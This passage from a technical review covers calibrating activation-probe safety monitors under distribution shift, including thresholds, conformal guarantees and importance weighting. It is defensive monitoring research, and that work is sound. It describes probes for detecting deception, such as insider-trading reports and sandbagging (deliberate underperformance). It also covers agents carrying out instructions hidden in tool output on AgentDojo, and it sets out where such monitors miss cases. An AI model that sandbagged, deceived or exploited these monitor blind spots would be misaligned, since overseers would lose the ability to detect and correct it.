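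None of the three methods can detect a change in P(y | x) alone, because each takes only activations, or scores computed from them, as input. If the prompts and the model stay the same, so do the distributions of the activations and of every statistic computed from them. A larger sample or a better test would not help. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the policy governing refusals among the things that can drift after deployment.

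Correctness probes also miss shifts that change the correct answer without changing the model's activations. For example, after a country elects a new president, a model may answer a question about who is president with the same activations and the same answer as before, even though that answer is now wrong.

Detecting such changes requires fresh labels, though perhaps not many. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with labels from another language model. In a simulation where a model started to receive questions it couldn't answer, this raised an alarm sooner. After a policy change, both the human labellers and the labelling model would need the new rules.

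### Five corrections and the data they need

| Correction | New data needed | Tests on refusal or abstention probes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for the base rate | The new base rate | Apparently none |
| Weighting by the density ratio | Unlabelled prompts | Apparently none |
| Resetting the threshold | Harmless prompts | Several |
| Refitting Platt or temperature scaling | Labelled prompts of both classes | Some, mostly without a separate test of the refit under a shift |
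| Retraining on more varied data | Many labelled prompts | Several |

The first two corrections therefore come largely from work on other classifiers. Probability theory still justifies them, but only under assumptions that may not hold for a new group of users.

### Adjusting for a new base rate

If harmful prompts made up a share π of the old data and make up π′ of the new data, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

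log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(π′ / (1 − π′)) − log(π / (1 − π))

For the earlier probe, trained on balanced data and used where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the formula lowers a probability of 99% to 9%. The formula is exact only for a pure prior shift. Because it doesn't change how prompts are ranked, it matters only if the system uses the probability itself, for instance to refuse whenever harm is more likely than not.

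*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) tested the correction on classifiers that detect emotions in text. The Brier score was 0.112 worse for a transferred classifier than for one trained on the new dataset. Adjusting for the known frequencies halved this gap to 0.055 and helped in 28 of 30 cases.

However, the new base rate is often unknown. One method estimates it without labels by averaging the corrected probabilities over the new inputs, correcting again with that average as the base rate, and repeating until the average stops changing. In the emotion experiments, this made the gap slightly larger than with no correction (0.122). A change of style that raises every score also raises the estimated base rate, just as an increase in positive cases would. Simulations in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) likewise show that the estimate gets worse as the original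 probabilities become less accurate, although it remained better than no correction.

Using a small labelled sample is safer. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds the same constant to each log-odds so that the mean corrected probability equals the share of positives in the sample.

Correcting for the true base rate can't help a classifier with no useful signal. In *MASH-Bench* (2026), a classifier of mass-shooting risk found none of the highest-risk cases from one source, either before or after correction with the actual class frequencies.

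### Weighting old examples

Under covariate shift, a developer can reuse the old calibration set by giving more weight to the kinds of prompt that have become more common. The right weight is the density ratio

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

A classifier that tells old prompts from new ones gives an estimate of this ratio. If the developer trains it on n_old and n_new examples, and c(x) is the probability it assigns to x being new, then

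w(x) ≈ [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] · (n_old / n_new)

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this formula with prompt embeddings. A developer would correct a refusal threshold by adjusting it until the flagged harmless examples carried a share α of the total weight.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmless calibration prompts are short instructions and 100 are pasted documents. The threshold flags 4% of the instructions and 14% of the documents, or 5% overall. If documents grow to half of the traffic, the false-positive rate rises to 9%. To correct for this, the developer weights each instruction by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each document by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted false-positive rate on the calibration set is then 9%, and the developer can raise the threshold until it falls to 5%. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on only 100 documents.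 The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 360 examples instead of 1,000. *CORA* (2026) uses the same kind of weights for an agent that operates a phone, with one weight per app and upper and lower limits on each weight.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this method works only if the label for a given input stays the same and the old data covers every kind of new input. If the calibration set contains no Telugu, no weighting can show how the probe scores Telugu prompts.

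When the conditions hold, the method can work well. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) applied a controlled shift to a model that predicts a robot's movements. At one strength of shift, learned weights raised the share of outcomes within the predicted range by 36 percentage points, to about 91%. As the shift grew, a few examples received an increasing share of the total weight.

Results on safety classifiers were much worse. In Leong's tests, old and new embeddings were so easy to tell apart that c(x) was close to 0 for every calibration example. Every weight fell to the allowed minimum, and because the weights were all equal, they had no effect. This happened silently for three of the four classifiers. A shift can thus be so easy to detect that this kind of weighting cannot correct it.

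Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made the calibration and new examples harder to separate and restored some variation in the weights. On one collection of jailbreaks, the share of cases in which the classifier's set of possible labels included the right one rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. But every calibration example was harmless and every new one was harmful, so the classes changed along with the inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weighting would restore a refusal threshold.

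### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the developer repeats the original calibration with harmless prompts from the new setting. Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds of their cyber-misuse probe in a similar way. They moved the threshold for users' requests and the threshold for the model's assistance by the same amount until they met the target on harmless validation sessions.

Mistral-7B's update from a base model to a chat model, described earlier, shows what a reset can and can't do. The table takes the rates that Shire and Kim measured on one dataset and applies them to 100,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful.

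| | FPR | TPR | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 39.6% | about 1,000 | 40 |
| After the update, old threshold | 15.1% | 79.1% | about 15,100 | 79 |
| After the update, new threshold | about 1% | 35.1% | about 1,000 | 35 |

The reset removed about 14,000 false alarms and lost 44 detections. Most of those detections had come from the excess of alarms, so it is fairer to compare detection after the reset with the original 39.6%. It was about four points lower, which means that the updated model's scores separate the highest-scoring harmless prompts from the harmful ones slightly less well. On a second dataset, detection was 71.3% before the update and 62.6% after the reset. In the other seven tests, detection after the reset was close to or above its original level.

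Losses can be larger when the new harmless prompts are closer to the attacks, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with real users' messages. In the earlier two-curve example, if the standard deviation of the harmless scores grows by half and the harmful scores don't change, raising the threshold to 2.47 restores the 5% false-positive rate but lowers detection from 91% to 70%.

The prompts used for the reset have to be harmless. Shire and Kim also tried a version that uses unlabelled traffic and keeps the overall share of flagged prompts constant. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, detection on one dataset fell to between 21% and 23%. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate and 40% detection flags about 1.4% of traffic when 1% is harmful. If it keeps flagging 1.4% when 5% is harmful, it can catch at most 28% of the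 harmful prompts, even if it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

Another label-free repair re-standardises each activation coordinate using its mean and standard deviation on new prompts. With a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts, this brought the false-positive rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target. With ordinary traffic, which was 99% harmless, the rate was at least 4.7 times its target, and on one dataset more than 20 times. The original mean lay between the two classes, so centring on harmless traffic moves typical harmless prompts to that point and raises their scores.

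### Refitting the probabilities

Harmless prompts are enough to set a false-positive rate, but accurate probabilities require labels for both classes. Temperature scaling needs fewer labels than Platt scaling because it has a single parameter, but it can't correct a constant shift in the scores.

In the emotion experiments, a constant fitted to labels from the new dataset reduced the gap in Brier score from 0.112 to 0.031. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.029 and isotonic regression to 0.023, so the constant alone achieved most of the improvement.

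The evidence on probes is less direct. In a 2026 evaluation of *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, a hallucination detector that combines activations from several layers, recalibration cut the ECE from 0.142 to 0.031, but the validation and test sets came from the same data, so this did not test recalibration under shift. Sadhu and colleagues' compliance detector was much better calibrated with Platt scaling fitted on the local domain than with scaling from another domain. However, the locally scaled detector also used a locally fitted direction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaling.

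Temperature scaling with labels from the original tasks sometimes helps too. Saeed and colleagues fitted a temperature on the original tasks, and the average ECE on shifted tasks fell from 0.126 to 0.087 for a small model and 0.078 for a larger one. The models were probably overconfident on both sets of tasks. On new subjects, though, the ECE was still between 0.08 and 0.17.

For refusal, the main obstacle is that harmful examples are scarce. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 labelled prompts contains one harmful prompt on average. A developer would have to collect more harmful prompts separately, fit Platt scaling on the enlarged sample, and then use the base-rate formula to correct for the inflated share of harmful prompts. The collected prompts would also need to resemble the attacks that real users send.

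### Retraining and selecting components

If the probe ranks new prompts badly, only a different probe can help. The experiments described earlier, by Schwarz on refusal and by Liu and colleagues on truthfulness, suggest that more varied training data is the best general remedy.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (ICML workshop, 2026), Yoo and Skapars kept the old training data but restricted the probe to a few directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception in role-play, then tested them on other kinds of deception. These included a model acting as a trader and reporting on a trade based on inside information, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

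They first computed the principal components of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then selected components one at a time from the top 100, each time adding the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples of the new kind of deception, and stopped when the gain was 0.001 or less. This selected 8 to 15 components on average. They fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone and tested the result on examples not used in the selection.

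| Probe | AUROC on insider-trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new kind of deception | 0.94–0.95 | 0.869 |

The transferred probe performed almost as well as one trained on the new data, but only because labels from the new data were used to choose it. A developer with those labels could train a new probe instead. The result is more useful for explaining why the ordinary probe failed. The role-play activations already contained directions that work elsewhere, but the ordinary probe gave too much weight to other directions.

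Choosing components without new labels was harder. Choosing the ones with the most variance worked only on a third test set, where the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874. For each component, Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, describe how the two groups differed, and rate how well that difference would generalise. Keeping the 19 components that got the top rating in two runs closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging.

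Nobody appears to have tried this selection on refusal or abstention probes. Yoo and Skapars report results for one model and one source of training data, and they report only AUROC, so a developer who used the method would still have to set a threshold on local prompts.

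## Can a statistical guarantee protect the threshold?

A statistical guarantee can protect a threshold from an unlucky sample of calibration prompts, but not from a change in what users send. The standard guarantees hold only if future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. In one experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, where the two distributions apparently differed, a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7%. A weighted form of the guarantee allows for some shifts, but developers can rarely estimate its weights reliably from activations. A limit on false alarms also doesn't ensure that the probe catches any attacks.

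### Building a threshold from ranked scores

Suppose a developer has scores for m harmless prompts and wants to flag at most a share α of future harmless prompts. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows in a simulation that the obvious method, setting the threshold so that a share α of the m scores exceed it, does not keep the true false-positive rate below α with high probability. With 200 prompts and a 5% limit, the true rate exceeds 5% about half the time.

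The same paper chooses the threshold by rank instead. Let T_r be the r-th highest calibration score, and let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless prompts exceed. T_r is too low if it falls below t, which happens when fewer than r calibration scores exceed t. Each score exceeds t with probability α, so if the prompts are independent,

P(T_r is too low) = Σ C(m, k) · α^k · (1 − α)^(m − k), summed from k = 0 to r − 1

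where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of m. The developer uses the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, say 5%.

With 200 prompts and a 5% limit, r is 5. A threshold set at the fifth-highest score flags about 2.5% of harmless prompts on average, so the developer gets 95% confidence of staying within the limit by flagging about half as many harmless prompts as it allows. In the earlier example, detection would fall from 91% to about 85%.

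If there are too few prompts, even the highest score may be too low. For r = 1, the probability above reduces to (1 − α)^m, the chance that all m scores fall below t. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Guaranteeing a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 prompts, and a 10% limit requires at least 29. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that with fewer prompts, no score qualifies as a threshold, because if the highest score can't guarantee the limit, no lower score can.

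The formula doesn't depend on the probe, so even a probe that returned random numbers could have a guaranteed false-positive rate. But the guarantee holds only if the calibration prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request aren't 59 independent prompts. A guarantee wouldn't have solved the problem that Tehabsim and colleagues found when they moved thresholds from Dolly to real users' messages. Their 200 Dolly prompts were more than enough for a 5% guarantee, but that guarantee would have applied only to prompts like those in Dolly.

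### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee that needs fewer calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Then the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. If the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest calibration score, the new score exceeds it with probability at most α. For a 5% limit, 19 prompts are enough. The threshold is then the highest of the 19 scores, and a new harmless prompt exceeds it one time in twenty.

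That 5% false-positive rate is an average over both calibration sets and new prompts. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) notes that the rate for any one calibration set varies around the average. With 19 calibration prompts, the true rate has a 38% chance (0.95^19) of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. With 200, it still exceeds 5% about 45% of the time, though usually by less.

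| False-positive limit | Cases needed for a conformal guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence in one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

The last row is the share of production traffic that Anthropic's system refused. A developer who calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months needs the guarantee in the right-hand column, because a guarantee that holds on average over possible calibration sets is of little help to someone who uses only one.

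A system can meet both guarantees and still be useless. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to limit how often a model gives a confident wrong answer, and notes that a model that always abstains also meets this limit.

### When a task has several checks

A probe that monitors an agent may check every step of a task, and false alarms accumulate over these checks as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. If the checks are independent, a 5% false alarm rate per check gives a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. A guarantee that holds for each check therefore doesn't keep the false alarm rate for the whole task at 5%.

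Checks of the same task are seldom independent, because they share a subject and much of their text. The share of tasks with an alarm stays at 5% if all ten checks always raise one together, but rises to 50% if no two ever do. A developer therefore can't tell from the rate per check how many tasks the system will interrupt.

The developer can fix this by calibrating on whole tasks, recording the highest score in each harmless task and applying the rank method to those scores. A task with ten checks then counts as one calibration case, so a 5% limit needs 59 harmless tasks rather than 59 steps. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea for a model's output, with one fixed threshold for every step and an alarm at the first step that crosses it. If later tasks have more steps than the calibration tasks, their highest scores will tend to be higher and the guarantee no longer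 applies.

Stricter thresholds catch fewer harmful steps. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% over ten independent checks, each check can have a false-positive rate of only about 0.5%. In the earlier worked example, this would lower the chance of catching a single harmful step from 91% to 67%.

### Four tests of guaranteed thresholds

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud applied rank-based thresholds to four prediction tasks, using 95% confidence and limits of 5% and 10% for each. One probe detects high-stakes prompts. Another predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B writes anything, whether it will refuse a request.

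The other two probes read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output, and the probe predicts whether the agent will carry them out. Gao ran each case ten times and used the highest score among the safe runs to measure false alarms. In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent works in a browser-based program for managing customers, and the probe predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

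| Activation probe | High-stakes prompts | Refusal | AgentDojo | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.934 | 0.803 | 0.874 |
| Independent negative cases for calibration | 69 | 372 | 100 | 23 |
| False alarms, 5% limit | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0% | no threshold |
| Positive cases caught, 5% limit | 50.0% | 71.9% | 5.3% | no threshold |
| False alarms, 10% limit | 2.0% | 8.7% | 18.7% | no threshold |
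| Positive cases caught, 10% limit | 64.6% | 77.8% | 52.6% | no threshold |

The refusal probe gave the best result. Some of its test requests were also in the training data, but on the 762 that weren't, the false-alarm rates were 1.8% and 6.4%, still within both limits. The probe caught 71% and 77% of the refusals among these requests.

Gao also built comparison monitors that read only the text, then combined them with the probes. At the 5% limit, adding the probes raised the share of high-stakes prompts caught from 38% to 64%, and the share of refusals from 61% to 72%. There was no gain on AgentDojo. None of the monitors met the standard Gao had set before looking at these detection rates, which was to catch 80% of positive cases at both limits.

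### Too little data, overlapping scores and shift

Gao separates three reasons for a guaranteed threshold to fail, and each calls for a different remedy.

The web agent had only 23 independent negative cases for calibration, but needed 29 to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Even a threshold at the highest score among those cases could only guarantee a limit of about 12%. The system therefore raised no alarms, which Gao doesn't count as a success. The high-stakes probe had a milder form of the same problem. With 69 cases, its threshold for a 5% limit had to be the highest score, and a threshold that high flags only 1.4% of negative cases on average. More cases would have allowed a lower threshold and better detection.

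For refusal, the main problem was that scores overlapped, with many requests that the model answers scoring as high as requests that it refuses. A threshold set at 5% without a guarantee caught 74.8% of refusals, only three percentage points more than the threshold with a guarantee. More calibration data would therefore have helped little, and only a better probe can reduce the overlap.

Gao tried to improve the refusal probe by training it to rank requests well at false-positive rates below 10%. At the 10% limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell, although the AUROC dropped from 0.934 to 0.918. Similar training for the 5% limit reduced detection to 57.4%. Gao had already seen the test results when designing these probes, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new data.

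Overlap was worse on AgentDojo. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions at least once.

AgentDojo also provides the clearest case of shift. The probe with the 10% limit is the monitor described earlier, which flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases instead of about four. The calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark but different user tasks, so even this modest change invalidated the guarantee.

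The result depends partly on counting ten attempts as one case. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the text-only monitor's false alarm rate was 20% with ten attempts per case and 8.8% with one, after recalibration each time. The 8.8% figure is imprecise because only 34 negative cases remained in the single-attempt test.

A monitor can also meet an overall limit on false flags while exceeding it in one group. At the 5% limit, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of negative AgentDojo cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the workplace chat program Slack. Guaranteeing 5% for each program would take at least 59 negative cases from each, and more to have 95% confidence in all the limits at once. A guarantee for every individual input is not achievable. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method offering such a guarantee for numerical predictions must give infinitely wide ranges on average.

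### Limiting the error rate of answers

For abstention, developers usually want to limit the share of answers that are wrong. Saeed and colleagues tested this with SHIFT-JEV, in which a language model chooses from a list of options and abstains if its estimated risk of error is too high.

They set the threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test. It tests candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, from strictest to loosest, and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate for each. Testing stops at the first candidate whose bound exceeds the limit, and the system uses the last one that passed. This gives 90% confidence that the true error rate is within the limit on data like the calibration data. Developers can also use the method with probes. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, describe an earlier system that set a linear probe's threshold this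 way to decide when a model should stop reasoning.

The only activation-based signal in SHIFT-JEV is the distance to the nearest reference examples, described earlier, which uses an input's average final-layer activation. This distance helps to decide which threshold applies and to detect shifts, but Saeed and colleagues kept it out of the risk score. They calculate that score from the probabilities of the options, the number of options, the probability of giving any valid option and, for the smaller model, whether the answer stays the same when the options are reordered.

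The tests covered nine shifted environments, including new subjects, changed class frequencies and reworded options. With three training runs, each model had 27 tests. The table gives averages for a 10% limit on wrong answers.

| Abstention rule | Answered, 0.6B model | Wrong, 0.6B model | Limits exceeded, 0.6B model | Answered, 4B model | Wrong, 4B model | Limits exceeded, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
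| Highest option probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for all inputs | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 of 27 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 of 27 |

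The conformal rule answers only when its prediction set contains a single option. It guarantees that the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, averaged over all questions, but this doesn't limit errors among the questions it answers. The rule in the last row applies the stricter of two thresholds, one from the original tasks and one from two tasks chosen to be different. It exceeded the fewest limits, but Saeed and colleagues found it only when they analysed the results, so it needs a new test.

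The average error rates are misleadingly low because an environment where the system answers nothing counts as having no errors. In one training run of the smaller model, the system answered no questions on two of the new subjects when it used the learned uncertainty score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model answered 18% of questions and got 27% of those wrong.

With a 5% limit, the full system stayed within the limit on both models, but it answered 0% of shifted questions on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger. The main cause was again too little calibration data. By the same formula, 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% requires 45 answers with no mistakes, and each mistake raises the number required. In one run, the strictest candidate threshold failed and testing stopped, although looser ones would have passed.

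The activation distance did little to prevent limits from being exceeded. Using it to assign inputs to thresholds changed the number of exceeded limits in only one comparison, from 14 to 12, at a 20% limit on the smaller model. Adding it to the risk score led to more exceeded limits. The total across the 5%, 10% and 20% limits rose from 16 to 20 on the smaller model and from 9 to 19 on the larger.

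The distance was more useful as an alarm. In simulated streams, the system switched to the stricter threshold when either the distance or the mix of predicted labels changed. On MMLU, 44% of streams exceeded the 10% limit for the smaller model, compared with 98% for the learned uncertainty score without switching. For the larger model, 84% still exceeded it, down from 100%.

No threshold helps much when the model's confidence doesn't reflect its mistakes. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from some questions, leaving only wrong answers, and the full system still answered about 60% of these questions.

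### Weighting the calibration scores

If only the mix of prompts has changed, a developer can keep a conformal guarantee by weighting the calibration scores. Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration prompt x_i a weight proportional to the density ratio w(x_i) defined earlier. For a new prompt x, the shares of the total weight are

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

p_new = w(x) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

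The threshold is the lowest calibration score for which the shares of all scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. The new prompt's share counts as belonging to an infinitely high score. With equal weights, the rule reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. The goal was to predict a range that would contain the measured noise 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal ranges contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, weighting by the true density ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated with a classifier raised it to 91.0%.

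The results varied more between splits with weighting than without a shift, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives bounds for a single calibration set, which become looser as the weights become more unequal.

### Why the weights are hard to estimate for activations

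The wing experiment was an easy case because it had five input variables and Tibshirani and colleagues had created the shift with a formula that logistic regression can fit exactly. But when they used a random forest instead, it sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that a measurement came from the new data, which gave that measurement an infinite weight. They had to limit the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. They also warn that the ratio of two high-dimensional densities is difficult to estimate, and an activation has thousands of dimensions.

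*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* explains that, even with text embeddings of 384 to 1,024 dimensions, a large shift can make a new prompt's estimated weight so much greater than that of any calibration prompt that its share p_new exceeds α. No finite threshold then satisfies the rule. In the earlier example of short instructions and pasted documents, the 1,000 calibration prompts had a total weight of 1,000. A new prompt with a weight of 60 would have 5.7% of the combined weight. With a 5% limit, the probe could never flag it, however high its score. The false-positive guarantee would still hold, but the probe would miss every attack with that weight.

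Leong's safety classifiers failed in the opposite way. Every calibration weight was at its minimum, so weighting changed nothing. Both failures occur because a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones too easily.

The domain-shift paper avoids infinite thresholds by replacing the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. This weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave in the old and new data, which a developer can't measure without labels from the new data. The researchers tested the method on 16 models and 272 pairs of multiple-choice subjects, calibrating on one subject in each pair and testing on the other. Ordinary conformal sets often contained the right answer less than 90% of the time, and for several models the median across pairs was below 90%. The new method raised the median for every model but also made the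 sets somewhat larger. Some pairs still fell below 90%, and the experiment used text embeddings and answer probabilities rather than probes.

Tibshirani and colleagues also note that the weights are easy to calculate when a shift comes entirely from a change in one simple variable, because the density ratio of that variable is enough. For a probe, that variable could be the language of the prompt. If Hindi rises from 5% to 20% of harmless traffic, each harmless Hindi prompt in the calibration set gets a weight of 4, whatever its activation. This works only if the Hindi prompts themselves stay the same and the calibration set already includes enough of them.

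A developer who can collect harmless prompts from the new traffic can use them to set a new threshold without importance weights. Fifty-nine independent prompts are enough to limit the false-positive rate to 5% with 95% confidence, and the guarantee holds until the traffic changes again.
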